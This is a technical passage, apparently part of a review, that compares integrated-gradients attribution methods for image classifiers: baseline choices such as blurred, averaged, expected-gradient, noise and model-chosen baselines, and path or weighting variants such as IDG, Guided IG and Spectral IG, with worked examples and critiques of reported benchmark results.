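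The number of steps needed also varies by case. Arras and colleagues increased the steps for each image from 300 to as many as 30,000 until the gap fell below 1%, and discarded the cases where it never did. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) used ordinary integrated gradients for comparison on a biological dataset with 6,941 features. The median gap was 0.003, but the largest was about 200,000 times the smallest. Some of the tiny gaps may be due more to errors that happened to cancel out than to accurate credits.

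Giving every case as many integration points as the hardest one needs is therefore wasteful. *XU-RS* used 2,048 points for only five of its 128 reference inputs, so its final calculation took 73,216 points instead of the 262,144 it would have taken with 2,048 for every input. *XU-RS* did not run the larger calculation, so how much accuracy it lost by using fewer points is unknown.

*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) tested a method that gives credit to 16,384 routes through a network instead of to pixels, and checked the individual credits as well as their total. The total was within 1% of the output change at 8 steps, the lowest number tested. The paper also compared each route's credit with its value at 512 steps. The lists of top-ranked routes at 64 and 512 steps overlapped by more than 0.9 on the vast majority of images.

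The relative mean squared error, which Schut and colleagues use to compare maps, is a suitable measure for pixels. It divides the sum of the squared differences between two maps by the sum of the squared credits in the reference map. In the example with w, a and b, the error is (0 + 1 + 1)/(1 + 1 + 1), or about 0.67, although the completeness gap is 0.

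## Choosing or averaging baselines

Adding points to the path makes the integral more accurate, but a pixel at its baseline value still gets no credit. To change that, a user can pick a different baseline, though most choices restore credit to some pixels and take it away from others. The user can also compute the credits for several baselines and average them. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) keep the baseline and change the path instead.

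### Baselines computed from the image

Pixels that match a single-colour baseline get no credit, whatever the colour. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* therefore tries baselines that vary from pixel to pixel. Its maximum distance baseline sets each pixel to the allowed value farthest from its own. In a greyscale image, that is white for a pixel darker than 0.5 and black for a brighter one. Every pixel is then at least 0.5 from its baseline value, so the difference factor never reduces its credit to zero. In the dark-centre example, with surround s = 1 and centre c = 0.05, the maximum distance baseline is s = 0 and c = 1, and both pixels get a credit of 0.475.

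The article objects that this baseline contains a lot of information about the image. It is a crude negative, and a network might recognise the object in it. The output would then change little between the baseline and the image, leaving little credit to divide among the pixels. The baseline also jumps from white to black as a pixel's brightness passes 0.5. On the evenly lit grey wall from the previous section, the credits of neighbouring pixels at 0.49 and 0.51 would grow from −0.1 and +0.1 to −5.1 and +5.1 if the average gradient stayed the same, so a faint speckle would become a strong one.

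A blurred copy of the photograph removes detail without inverting anything. Each baseline pixel is a weighted average of the original pixel and its neighbours, so pixels that resemble their surroundings lose credit. For example, blur a row of six pixels by replacing each with the average of itself and its immediate neighbours, keeping the end pixels as they are:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 |
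|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blurred baseline | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| Difference factor | 0 | 0 | −0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |

Only the two pixels at the edge can receive credit. A black beetle would therefore get credit along its outline but not in the middle of its body, unless the blur were wide enough to mix the body with the background.

Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2025), in *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations*, applied the blurred baseline to photographs that were already blurred and got largely uninformative maps. Blurring these photographs again hardly changes them, so most difference factors are small. Choi et al. also point out that a network trained on blurred copies can be as confident about the blurred baseline as about the original, in which case the baseline fails the 2017 test of a near-zero score.

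### Black plus white

XRAI adds up pixel credits within regions of a picture and ranks the regions. It uses both a black and a white baseline. Kapishnikov and colleagues argue that this treats all pixels equally. A pixel with brightness x is x away from black and 1 − x away from white, and these distances always sum to 1.

But integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient by the signed difference between the input and the baseline. For a pixel with value x, this difference is x from black and x − 1 from white. The two sum to 2x − 1, which is 0 for a mid-grey pixel (x = 0.5). The table assumes an average gradient of 2 on both paths.

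| Brightness | Credit, black baseline | Credit, white baseline | Average | Average of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The argument for equal treatment holds only in the last column, where the program drops the signs before averaging. XRAI cannot drop them, because it ranks a region by the sum of its credits, and positive and negative evidence must offset each other in that sum. Without the signs, the credits would also no longer add up to a difference in output.

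The black beetle is an easy test of the combination. Its body is as far from mid-grey as a pixel can be, so a plain mid-grey baseline would also have let it receive credit. A mid-grey moth would be a harder test.

### Averaging in a linear model

The zero at mid-grey is an instance of a general result. Take a linear model, F(x) = b + w₁x₁ + … + w_n x_n. The slope for feature i is w_i everywhere, so with a baseline x' the credit is w_i(x_i − x'_i). Averaging over K baselines, and writing m_i for the average of their values for feature i, gives

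(1/K) × Σ_k w_i(x_i − x'_i⁽ᵏ⁾) = w_i(x_i − m_i)

This is the credit from a single baseline whose values are the averages m_i. So averaging a hundred baselines for a linear model still gives zero credit to every feature whose value equals its average across those baselines. Averaging a black and a white baseline gives the same credit as using a mid-grey one, and so does averaging enough uniform-noise baselines.

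In a nonlinear model, the average gradient depends on where the path starts. Write g_i for the average gradient from a particular baseline and ḡ_i for its mean over all the baselines. Then

average credit of feature i = (x_i − m_i) × ḡ_i − Cov(x'_i, g_i)

The covariance Cov(x'_i, g_i) is the mean of the product x'_i × g_i minus the product of the two means. It is zero in a linear model because g_i is constant. When a feature equals its average baseline value, the attribution's other term is zero, so any credit must come from the covariance.

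The dark-centre model F = s(1 − c) illustrates both terms. For a white surround with a mid-grey centre, c = 0.5, the output is 0.5. The average gradient with respect to the centre is −0.5 from a black baseline and −1 from a white one, so the centre's credits are −0.25 and 0.5. These average 0.125, all of it from the covariance. A mid-grey baseline instead gives the centre a credit of 0.

For the original input, with the centre at 0.05, the choices compare as follows.

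| Baseline | Credit of surround | Credit of centre | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.975 | −0.025 | 0.95 |
| White | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Black and white, averaged | 0.4875 | 0.4625 | 0.95 |
| Mid-grey | 0.3625 | 0.3375 | 0.70 |
| Uniform noise, averaged | 0.3625 | 0.3375 | 0.70 |

Averaging over black and white baselines is clearly better than using black alone, because it credits both conditions for the output about equally. But a single mid-grey baseline gives the centre most of the same increase in credit. Averaging gives each pixel 0.125 more credit than mid-grey does, and only because the model multiplies s by 1 − c.

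Uniform noise adds no extra credit for this model, because the extra credit equals half the covariance between the surround and the centre across the baselines. In the black and white images, the two pixels are dark together or bright together, so their covariance is 0.25. In uniform noise, every pixel varies independently, so the covariance is 0. A white surround with a mid-grey centre would again give the centre no credit on average. Averaging many noise images removes the random speckle of a single one, but it can bring back a systematic gap at the middle of the scale.

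### Expected gradients

Photographs are a more natural source of baselines than noise. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, introduced expected gradients, which averages integrated gradients over baselines from the training data. If D is the distribution of the data, the credit is

EG_i(x) = E[(x_i − x'_i) × ∂F(x' + α(x − x'))/∂x_i], with x' drawn from D and α uniform between 0 and 1

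E stands for the average over both random choices. In practice, a program draws k training examples, picks one random position on the path from each, computes the gradient there, and averages the k products, without computing the full integral for any single baseline. The credits add up to F(x) minus the average output over the training data, so they explain why this prediction differs from the average.

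Erion and colleagues wanted a method fast enough to use during training, where they penalised networks for undesirable attributions. They found that one sample per training example was enough for training, because the errors average out over many examples. Explaining a single image takes far more samples. With 500 samples for each method, *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* found that the total of the credits was further from its theoretical value for expected gradients than for integrated gradients.

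A feature still gets no credit if it has the same value in the input and in every training example, such as a corner pixel that is black in every picture, because its difference factor is always 0. A feature whose value equals the training average gets no credit in a linear model, and in any other model its credit is just the covariance term.

Expected gradients can still credit important pixels that a black baseline misses. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes a network trained on images of handwritten digits in which the brightness of the top-left corner revealed the digit y, because it was set to 255 × y/9. Deleting the corner confirmed that the network relied on it, and expected gradients highlighted it. For the digit 0 the corner is black, so integrated gradients with a black baseline would give it zero credit.

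Erion and colleagues also ran 18 benchmarks on synthetic data with correlated features, and expected gradients beat integrated gradients in 17. They report a p-value of 0.000072, the probability of at least 17 heads in 18 fair coin tosses. This treats the benchmarks as independent, although they are variants of one procedure. Most margins were small, such as 3.731 against 3.667.

Later results on photographs are mixed. In *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, Murphy and Shrestha (2026) tested both methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50. They used a baseline of zeros for integrated gradients. Because they normalised the images with ImageNet statistics, zero presumably meant the average colour.

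| Measure (higher is better) | Integrated gradients | Expected gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion minus deletion, pixels ranked by size of credit | 0.080 | 0.085 |
| Insertion minus deletion, pixels ranked by positive credit | 0.076 | 0.086 |
| Share of positive credit on the object | 0.518 | 0.505 |
| Agreement between summed credits and the effect of removing pixels | 0.020 | 0.014 |

Expected gradients does slightly better than the zero baseline on two measures and slightly worse on two. In a linear model, averaging attributions over baselines drawn from the training photographs would give the same result as using the average photograph as the baseline, and that average should be close to the zero baseline here. ResNet-50 is far from linear, but sampling whole photographs still gained little over using the average colour.

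### Baselines close to the input

SmoothGrad adds Gaussian noise to an image many times and averages the resulting gradients. Expected gradients can use the same noisy images as baselines. If x' = x + ε, where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, then the difference factor is −ε_i and the path runs from the noisy image back to the clean one.

In a linear model, baselines whose mean is the input give every feature zero credit on average, whatever its value. Averaging over these baselines therefore uses images similar to SmoothGrad's but measures something different.

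| Method | What multiplies the gradient | Average credit in a linear model |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | nothing | w_i |
| SmoothGrad, multiplied by the noisy input | x_i + ε_i | w_i x_i |
| Expected gradients with Gaussian baselines | −ε_i | 0 |

In a smooth nonlinear model with little noise, the average credit is about −½σ² × ∂²F/∂x_i², so it depends on how fast the slope changes at the input, not on the slope itself. For F = x², the average credit is −σ² at every x, even though the slope 2x varies in size and sign. In the dark-centre model, it is 0 for both pixels because the output is linear in each pixel when the other is fixed.

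*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* limits the noise to valid pixel values, which changes this result. The baselines for a black pixel can then only be brighter than the pixel, so it gets some credit even in a linear model. As σ grows, the baselines approach uniform noise.

Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, also place their reference points around the input, but they leave out the path. SmoothTaylor draws R points z⁽¹⁾, …, z⁽ᴿ⁾ by adding Gaussian noise to the input and computes

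SmoothTaylor_i(x) = (1/R) × Σ_r (x_i − z_i⁽ʳ⁾) × ∂F(z⁽ʳ⁾)/∂x_i

Each term in SmoothTaylor uses Taylor's theorem, which approximates the change in output between two nearby points by slope times distance. The points must be close enough for the approximation to hold, but far enough apart to have different gradients. A ReLU network divides its input space into zones where the gradient is constant, so if the noise never leaves the input's own zone, the method averages identical gradients. Goh and colleagues prove that, with Gaussian noise, SmoothTaylor is SmoothGrad applied to the gradient multiplied by the noise.

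The comparison used 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The perturbation score tracks the model's output as random pixel values replace the 30 highest-ranked patches, each 15 by 15 pixels. The roughness score measures how much neighbouring pixels differ in the attribution map, at several resolutions. Lower is better for both scores.

| Baseline or reference points | Perturbation, DenseNet121 | Perturbation, ResNet152 | Roughness, DenseNet121 | Roughness, ResNet152 |
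|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 23.63 | 22.87 | 1.52 | 1.51 |
| One noise image | 21.51 | 21.05 | 1.62 | 1.54 |
| 20 noise images, averaged | 21.43 | 21.02 | 1.39 | 1.32 |
| SmoothTaylor, σ = 0.5, 150 points | 21.20 | 20.95 | 1.19 | 1.10 |

Replacing the zero baseline with a single noise image accounts for most of the improvement in the perturbation score. Averaging over 20 noise images makes the map smoother but hardly changes which patches it ranks highest. The test may favour noise baselines because it fills removed patches with uniform random values, which is also how Goh and colleagues generate their baselines.

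SmoothTaylor's gain is harder to interpret because its credits in a linear model would be pure sampling error. With σ = 0.5 and 150 points, the noise typically averages about 0.04 away from zero, so a feature with a slope of 2 would get a credit of about 0.08 with a random sign. In a map of absolute values, steep features would tend to look brighter than flat ones, even though every feature's exact credit is 0. How much this happens in deep networks is unclear, but some of the maps' quality may come from the gradient's size rather than the difference factor.

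### Local training images as baselines

In *Local Path Integration for Attribution*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues run the training images through the network, cluster them by output, and pick representative images from each cluster as baselines. To explain the network's output for a photograph, they find the photograph's cluster and average over the baselines from that cluster only.

Yang and colleagues motivate this with a model whose slopes change partway along the path. Its output is x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. At the input (1.5, 1.5), x₁ has three times the slope of x₂. But integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros gives 2.5 to x₁ and 3.5 to x₂, because two thirds of the path lies in the region where x₂ has the larger slope. They propose a baseline in the same linear region as the input, which gives x₁ three times the credit of x₂.

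That ratio also requires both features to be equally far from their baseline values. With the baseline (1.4, 1.1), which is in the same region, x₁ gets 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 and x₂ gets 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. A local baseline removes the influence of distant slopes but keeps the difference factor, so features that the input shares with its cluster tend to lose credit. If most images in a beetle's cluster had a dark centre, the beetle's dark centre would get little credit. The clusters are broad, which limits this loss. Yang and colleagues used nine clusters for one network and seven for another, so each cluster covers more than a hundred of ImageNet's 1,000 classes on average.

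To compare the methods, they defined a score called DiffID, the difference between insertion and deletion. The test makes two versions of a photograph, one keeping the highest-ranked pixels and the other keeping the same number of the lowest-ranked, and replaces the rest with an average value. DiffID is the network's output for the first version minus its output for the second, averaged over all proportions of pixels kept. The formula as printed deletes the lowest-ranked pixels in both versions, which would make them identical, so the second version must delete the highest-ranked pixels instead. Since both versions contain artificial pixels, the subtraction partly cancels the effect of showing the network unnatural images.

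Subtracting the reported deletion scores from the insertion scores gives the following differences, from 50,000 photographs.

| Ranking | Baseline | VGG-16 | ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | – | 0.000 | −0.001 |
| Gradient at the input | none | 0.214 | 0.312 |
| Integrated gradients | zeros | 0.203 | 0.064 |
| Expected gradients | training images | 0.263 | 0.267 |
| Local path integration | training images from the same cluster | 0.312 | 0.290 |

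Training images score better than zeros as baselines on both networks, and local ones score better than random ones. But on ResNet-34 the plain gradient has the largest difference in the table, so these figures do not support the claim that local path integration consistently outperforms all related methods. The low score for zeros on ResNet-34 is suspicious because the deletion score, 0.425, is worse than the 0.356 of a random order, while the insertion score is well above random. Integrated gradients used only 20 steps, which may have added numerical error. Yang and colleagues also used 20 gradients per image for the other two methods, and they report that expected gradients improves with more.

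### Baselines that the model chooses

Choi and colleagues object to fixed baselines because each one treats some visual property, such as darkness or smoothness, as irrelevant. Their method, UNI, searches for a baseline with the network's help:

1. Take a copy of the network and change its weights by one step that makes its prediction for this image worse. They call this unlearning.
2. Search for a small change to the image that makes the original network's output match the copy's output for the unchanged image. The search takes 10 steps and limits the total size of the change to 0.25.
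3. Use the changed image as the baseline and apply integrated gradients with 15 steps.

The formula keeps the factor x_i − x'_i, so a pixel that the search does not change gets zero credit, but no particular colour is at a disadvantage. In the simplest case, the search moves each pixel against its gradient g_i by t × g_i. The factor is then t × g_i, and the pixel's credit is about t × g_i², whatever its colour. Pixels whose gradients are small near the input lose credit, which could bring back the saturation problem that the path was meant to avoid.

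The changes are also tiny. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a total change of 0.25 moves a typical value by about 0.0006, less than a fifth of one step on a 256-level brightness scale from 0 to 1. The 2017 advice was to avoid baselines like this one, which may be an adversarial image and may be too close to the input to leave the flat region. Choi and colleagues instead favour a nearby baseline, arguing that it keeps the path out of regions unrelated to the prediction.

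On six ImageNet networks, UNI's insertion scores (higher is better) ranged from 0.56 to 0.71, against 0.21 to 0.38 for integrated gradients with a black baseline. Its deletion scores (lower is better) ranged from 0.06 to 0.19, against 0.10 to 0.26. After an attack designed to alter the map without changing the predicted class, 37.3% of UNI's 1,000 highest-ranked pixels on ResNet-18 remained in the top 1,000, against 20.0% for integrated gradients. UNI therefore did substantially better than the black baseline in these tests. The tests don't show how much of the improvement comes from avoiding a colour bias, because UNI also shortens the path and changes its direction.

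Morasso and colleagues set three conditions for a baseline in a two-class problem. It should lie on the decision boundary, where the model gives each class a probability of 0.5. It should resemble the training data, and it should be the closest such point to the input, so that the path does not cross the boundary again. Their search starts at the input and moves towards a randomly chosen example of the class that currently has the lower probability. The steps get smaller as the probability approaches 0.5, and the search stops at 0.5.

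If a model's probability depends on a weighted sum w₁x₁ + … + w_n x_n + b, the closest boundary point differs from the input in each feature by an amount proportional to that feature's weight. Feature i's share of the credit is w_i² divided by the sum of all the squared weights. With weights 3 and 1, the shares are 90% and 10% at every input off the boundary, so no feature loses credit because of its value.

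But this result depends on the units. Measuring x₁ in units ten times smaller changes its weight from 3 to 0.3 and leaves the model's predictions the same, but x₁'s share falls from 90% to about 8% because the new units change which point is closest. With a fixed baseline, the share would stay the same, because integrated gradients satisfies affine scale invariance. To find the closest point in a table of ages and incomes, a user would first have to decide how many years of age equal a thousand dollars of income when measuring distance.

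Morasso and colleagues tested the search only on synthetic data, using cases with two or three features and simulated brain images in which 53 of 5,290 pixels carried information. In the two-feature cases, the search found the same boundary as an exact method. The best baselines gave only positive credits, as intended. In the linear case, choosing the closest point guarantees this result, because each difference has the same sign as the weight it multiplies. The positive credits there are therefore not independent evidence that the credits are right.

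With many classes, a neutral prediction gives each of the C classes a probability of 1/C. Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, use this prediction as the reference and let the method find an image that produces it. They first plan a path between predictions. If p is the network's prediction and q the neutral one, the path in terms of square roots of probabilities is

s(α) = [sin((1 − α)θ) × √p + sin(αθ) × √q] / sin θ, where θ = arccos(Σ_c √(p_c q_c))

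Squaring the entries of s(α) gives the probabilities at position α on the path, which here starts at the input's prediction. This path is the shortest under the Fisher–Rao metric, a measure of distance between probability distributions. With two classes, a path from 90% to 50% passes through 72.4% at its midpoint, while a straight line would pass through 70%.

The method then changes the image in small steps so that the network's predictions roughly follow this route. Each step accounts for how strongly the prediction responds to each direction of change, and limits how much the prediction and the pixels change. A pixel's credit is the sum, over all steps, of its change multiplied by its gradient at that step.

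Under this scheme, no colour automatically gets zero credit, but a pixel that the search leaves unchanged still does. The search also may not reach a neutral prediction, and the credits add up to the difference between the model's output for the original image and its output for the image the search reaches. The baselines for two photographs may therefore differ in how neutral they are. On six ImageNet architectures, Martino and Tschiatschek report the clearest gain on the Magnitude Aligned Scoring test, and competitive results on tests that alter pixels in order of credit.

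### Replacing the baseline with a distribution

Murphy and Shrestha keep the average over many images but change the path. Their method, Reveal-IG, follows a path through probability distributions and uses the network's expected output instead of its output for one image. At the start, each normalised pixel value has a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At the end, the mean is the pixel's value in the photograph and the standard deviation is 0.25. This gradually reveals the photograph, and each pixel gets credit for both the shift in its mean and the narrowing of its distribution.

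Narrowing the distribution can give credit to a pixel at the average value. For F = x², the expected output is the squared mean plus the variance. Revealing x = 0 leaves the mean at 0 but lowers the variance from 1 to 0.0625, so x gets an attribution of −0.9375. This makes sense because a value of 0 gives a lower output than most other values. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 would give x an attribution of 0.

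The narrowing has no effect in a linear model, because the expected output depends only on the means. A pixel at its average value still gets zero credit. The same happens in the dark-centre model when the two pixels have independent distributions with means of 0.5. The expected output is then the mean surround times (1 − mean centre), whatever the standard deviations, so a mid-grey centre gets zero credit.

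Reveal-IG is also less affected by the model's behavior far from the input being explained. In a two-feature experiment, Murphy and Shrestha moved a small bump in the output around a circle and recorded the attributions at a fixed point far from the bump. The attributions from integrated gradients changed sharply when the bump crossed the line from the baseline to that point. Those from Reveal-IG changed less, because its early distributions average over a wide area. On ImageNet, with ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, they report that Reveal-IG ranked first or second on every measure, with the largest gains on measures that use the sign of the attributions. It used 500 samples per image, 10 at each of 50 steps.

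## Changing the path or the weight of its points

A researcher can reduce the noise from the plateau by keeping the straight path and giving some of its points more weight, or by sending the path through other images. Reweighting still multiplies each feature's gradient by the difference between its input and baseline values, so a feature at its baseline value still gets zero credit. A new path can give that feature credit only if it moves the feature away from its baseline value and back, or starts from a different baseline.

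### Weighting points by how fast the output changes

With a weight g(α) on each point of the line, the credit becomes

credit_i = (x_i − x'_i) × ∫₀¹ g(α) × ∂F(x' + α(x − x'))/∂x_i dα

Ordinary integrated gradients sets the weight g to 1 everywhere. Left IG sets it to 1 until the output has completed 90% of its change, and to 0 afterwards. Walker and colleagues' Integrated Decision Gradients (IDG) uses the directional derivative dF/dα as the weight, so a gradient counts heavily where the output climbs steeply and not at all where it stays the same.

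In the earlier model F = min(1, 4w) + 5(u − v), only w raises the output, at a rate of 4 until α = 0.25. The methods divide the credit as follows.

| Method | Weight | Credit of w | Credit of u | Credit of v | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 1 | 5 | −5 | 1 |
| Left IG | 1 until α = 0.225, then 0 | 0.9 | 1.125 | −1.125 | 0.9 |
| IDG | 4 until α = 0.25, then 0 | 4 | 5 | −5 | 4 |

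A saliency map shows only the relative sizes of credits. The credit of u is 5 times that of w with integrated gradients and 1.25 times with the other two methods. Neither of those two methods completely removes the credits of u and v, because these features have the same slopes during the rise as on the plateau.

IDG's credits do not satisfy completeness. They add up to the integral of (dF/dα)², which is 4 in this example although the output changes by 1. If a logit rises at a constant rate from 0 to 7.2 over the first fifth of the path, the credits sum to 36² × 0.2 = 259 rather than 7.2. Walker and colleagues claim completeness for models whose output never falls along the path. Their proof rewrites the integral with the output as its variable and concludes that IDG is a path method. The conclusion does not follow, because a path method gives the same credits at any speed of travel, while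 IDG's weight makes its credits depend on the speed. Where the output falls, the weight is negative, so a feature that lowers the output there gets positive credit.

Walker and colleagues also place the points unevenly. They first evaluate the output at N evenly spaced points, then distribute M gradient evaluations among the intervals in proportion to the rise in each. In their example, this puts 31 of 50 evaluations on the climb instead of 10. With N = M = 50, an interval that contributes less than 1% of the rise gets no gradient evaluations, so this sampling already skips most of the plateau.

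In the comparison on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, IDG had the best score of five methods in all twelve combinations of test and network. On ResNet-101 its insertion score was 0.592, against 0.535 for Left IG and 0.498 for integrated gradients. Another experiment on ResNet-101 tested the weight and the sampling separately.

| Method | Points | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
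|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Even | 0.513 | 0.167 |
| Integrated gradients | Concentrated on the rise | 0.532 | 0.146 |
| IDG | Even | 0.546 | 0.135 |
| IDG | Concentrated on the rise | 0.586 | 0.110 |

Walker and colleagues conclude that the weight solves the saturation problem and the sampling only helps. By these figures, though, the weight alone accounts for about half of the total improvement, and the sampling adds the rest.

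The IDG formula includes the difference factor, but the printed algorithm omits it, so a program that follows the algorithm line by line would produce a different map from the formula.

### Path-sampled integrated gradients

*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* averages the credits from many baselines, all on the line between the original baseline and the input. A baseline at position s uses only the gradients between s and the input. The gradient at α therefore counts for every baseline with s ≤ α, and its weight in the average is the probability of drawing such a baseline. If s is uniform between 0 and 1, the weight is α, and a single weighted sum replaces the average:

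credit_i = (x_i − x'_i) × ∫₀¹ α × ∂F(x' + α(x − x'))/∂x_i dα

This takes no more computation than ordinary integrated gradients. The credits add up to F(x) minus the average output at the sampled baselines, so completeness holds only in this modified form. The paper presents the change as an advantage because unusual model behavior at any one baseline then affects the credits less.

Its main result is that the variance of a credit is proportional to the integral of the squared weight if the gradient errors at different points are uncorrelated, as the paper assumes. This integral is 1 for ordinary integrated gradients and ∫α² dα = 1/3 for the weight α, so using that weight reduces the variance to one third of its ordinary value.

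But the weight also shrinks the signal. If a feature's true slope is constant along the path, its credit falls to ∫α dα = 1/2, so the variance relative to the squared signal rises by a factor of (1/3)/(1/2)² = 4/3. Multiplying every ordinary credit by 0.58 would also cut the variance to a third, without changing the relative noise. For a constant slope, no choice of weights gives lower relative noise than equal weights under this assumption.

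The paper's experiment includes this case. It added Gaussian noise to the gradients of three functions of three variables, with 1,000 trials for each. For x₁ + x₂ + x₃, the variance fell to 0.336 of its original value. Because this function has constant slopes, each credit halved, so the relative variance rose by about 34%. The other two functions, one quadratic and one S-shaped, gave ratios of 0.334 and 0.339. These trials confirm the arithmetic, but they do not test whether real networks meet the assumption, because the noise was generated to be uncorrelated.

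The weight α can help a feature whose slope grows towards the input. If the slope is proportional to α, the credit falls only to two thirds of its unweighted value, and the relative variance falls to three quarters. The paper argues that gradients near the baseline deserve less weight because a black image is unlike the training data and the model may behave erratically there. This is plausible, and Myana and colleagues found noisy gradients at the start of the path, where the model's output is flat.

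Saturation is more common near the input. For Inception-v3, where the plateau begins at α = 0.28 on average, weighting each point by α puts 92% of the weight on the plateau, compared with 72% under equal weights. In the three-feature model, this weighting gives w 0.125, u 2.5 and v −2.5, so u gets 20 times as much credit as w instead of 5 times. Weighting by 1 − α would reduce the variance by the same factor but put only 52% of the weight on the plateau. The variance result is therefore no reason to favour points near the input.

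### Guided IG: small gradients first

Changing the path does not change the attributions for the three-feature model. When a model is a sum of functions of single features, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, feature i gets f_i(x_i) − f_i(x'_i) on every path from the baseline x' to the input x. A different path can reduce noise only where features interact.

Kapishnikov and colleagues wanted the path with the least total movement of credit, counting increases and decreases alike. Finding it would require knowing the model's output everywhere, so their method, Guided IG, makes a simple choice at each step instead:

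1. Compute the gradient at the current image, starting from the baseline.
2. Among the pixels that have not yet reached their final values, pick the 10% with the smallest absolute gradients.
3. Move only those pixels towards their values in the photograph.
4. Multiply each pixel's change by its gradient and add the product to its credit.
5. Repeat until every pixel has arrived.

Guided IG moves pixels with steep slopes later, when their slopes may have shrunk. For example, if F = w + 5b(1 − w), with a baseline of zeros and the input (1, 1), the output rises from 0 to 1, and b has no effect at the input because w = 1. On the straight line, b has an average slope of 2.5, so integrated gradients gives 2.5 to b and −1.5 to w. Guided IG moves w first because its slope is 1, while b's is 5. At w = 0.8 the two slopes are equal, and both features move together until w reaches 1. Then b moves the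 rest of the way at a slope of 0. Guided IG therefore gives 0.9 to w and 0.1 to b.

Guided IG keeps completeness. The earlier limit on credit also still holds, because each pixel moves only towards its final value, so a pixel at its baseline value still gets zero credit. In the dark-centre example with a black baseline, the centre's slope is 0 at the start, so the centre moves first and gets no credit. The surround then gets all 0.95. Integrated gradients gave the centre −0.025, so Guided IG does not recover the centre's missing credit.

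The path can also pass through images unlike any photograph. To limit this, Kapishnikov and colleagues force it through evenly spaced points, called anchors, on the straight line. More anchors bring the result closer to integrated gradients. The researchers scored each map by the probability that a random pixel inside a region marked by human annotators gets more credit than a random pixel outside it, so 0.5 is chance level.

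| Images and network | Integrated gradients | Guided IG, no anchors | Guided IG, 20 anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.629 | 0.705 | 0.691 |
| ImageNet, Inception | 0.655 | 0.712 | 0.696 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.669 | 0.711 | 0.706 |
| Open Images, ResNet | 0.557 | 0.630 | 0.624 |
| Retina scans, Inception-v4 | 0.833 | 0.619 | 0.863 |

The free path does best on photographs. On the retina scans, it scores below a simple edge detector, which reached 0.643, and anchors are essential. The sample of 165 scans is small, but the drop is too large to ignore. Kapishnikov and colleagues suggest 20 anchors as a default, which performs only slightly worse on photographs. The method is slow for a single image because each step depends on the one before, which rules out processing the points in parallel.

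Zhuo and Ge (2024) found in *IG²* that Guided IG reduced noise on ImageNet photographs but still left gaps in the maps, most visibly on black objects.

### Spectral Integrated Gradients: large patterns first

Kim and colleagues start from the difference between the input and the baseline and treat each colour channel as a matrix of numbers. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into a sum of simple patterns, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, in which each pattern is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers. The singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … measure the size of the patterns. Large ones tend to carry the broad layout of a photograph and small ones its texture and noise. Spectral Integrated Gradients adds the large patterns first:

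γ(α) = x' + Σ_k φ_k(α) × σ_k u_k v_kᵀ

The factor φ_k rises evenly from 0 to 1 as α goes from s_k to s_k + ω, where s_k = (1 − ω)(1 − σ_k/σ₁). Kim and colleagues set ω to 0.4. The largest pattern then enters between α = 0 and 0.4, a pattern half as large between 0.3 and 0.7, and the faintest between 0.6 and 1. With ω = 1, all the patterns enter together and the path is the straight line.

The path ends at the photograph, so completeness holds. Unlike Guided IG, it can move a black pixel away from black and back again. Take an image of two by two pixels, three white and one black, with a black baseline. The decomposition has two patterns:

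| Pixel | Photograph | First pattern | Second pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1 | 1.17 | −0.17 |
| Top right | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Bottom left | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0.45 | −0.45 |

With ω = 0.4, the black pixel brightens to 0.41 and then darkens to 0. Suppose the model detects a dark spot by multiplying the average of the three white pixels by 1 minus the black one. The black pixel loses some credit while it brightens, but gains more while it darkens, because the other pixels are bright by then. It ends with 0.22 of the total credit of 1, while integrated gradients and Guided IG both give it 0.

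Whether a black pixel's value changes along the path depends on the rest of the picture. If its whole row or its whole column is black, every pattern is 0 there and the pixel gets no credit. The black border of a medical scan would therefore get none, although a black beetle surrounded by bright background would get some. In a picture with a single pattern, such as the two-pixel dark-centre example, the path is the straight line, so the attributions stay the same. The path can also take pixels outside the valid range. In the table's example, the top left pixel reaches about 1.16, which is brighter than white.

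Kim and colleagues chose the order to reduce noise, and they justify it with the theorem that the first k patterns give the smallest squared error of any matrix built from k patterns. They acknowledge that this does not make the credits faithful to the model. Their experiments suggest that the particular decomposition matters. Averaged over three datasets and three networks, their method had a DiffID score of 0.405, while three other methods that put coarse structure before fine detail scored between 0.273 and 0.351.

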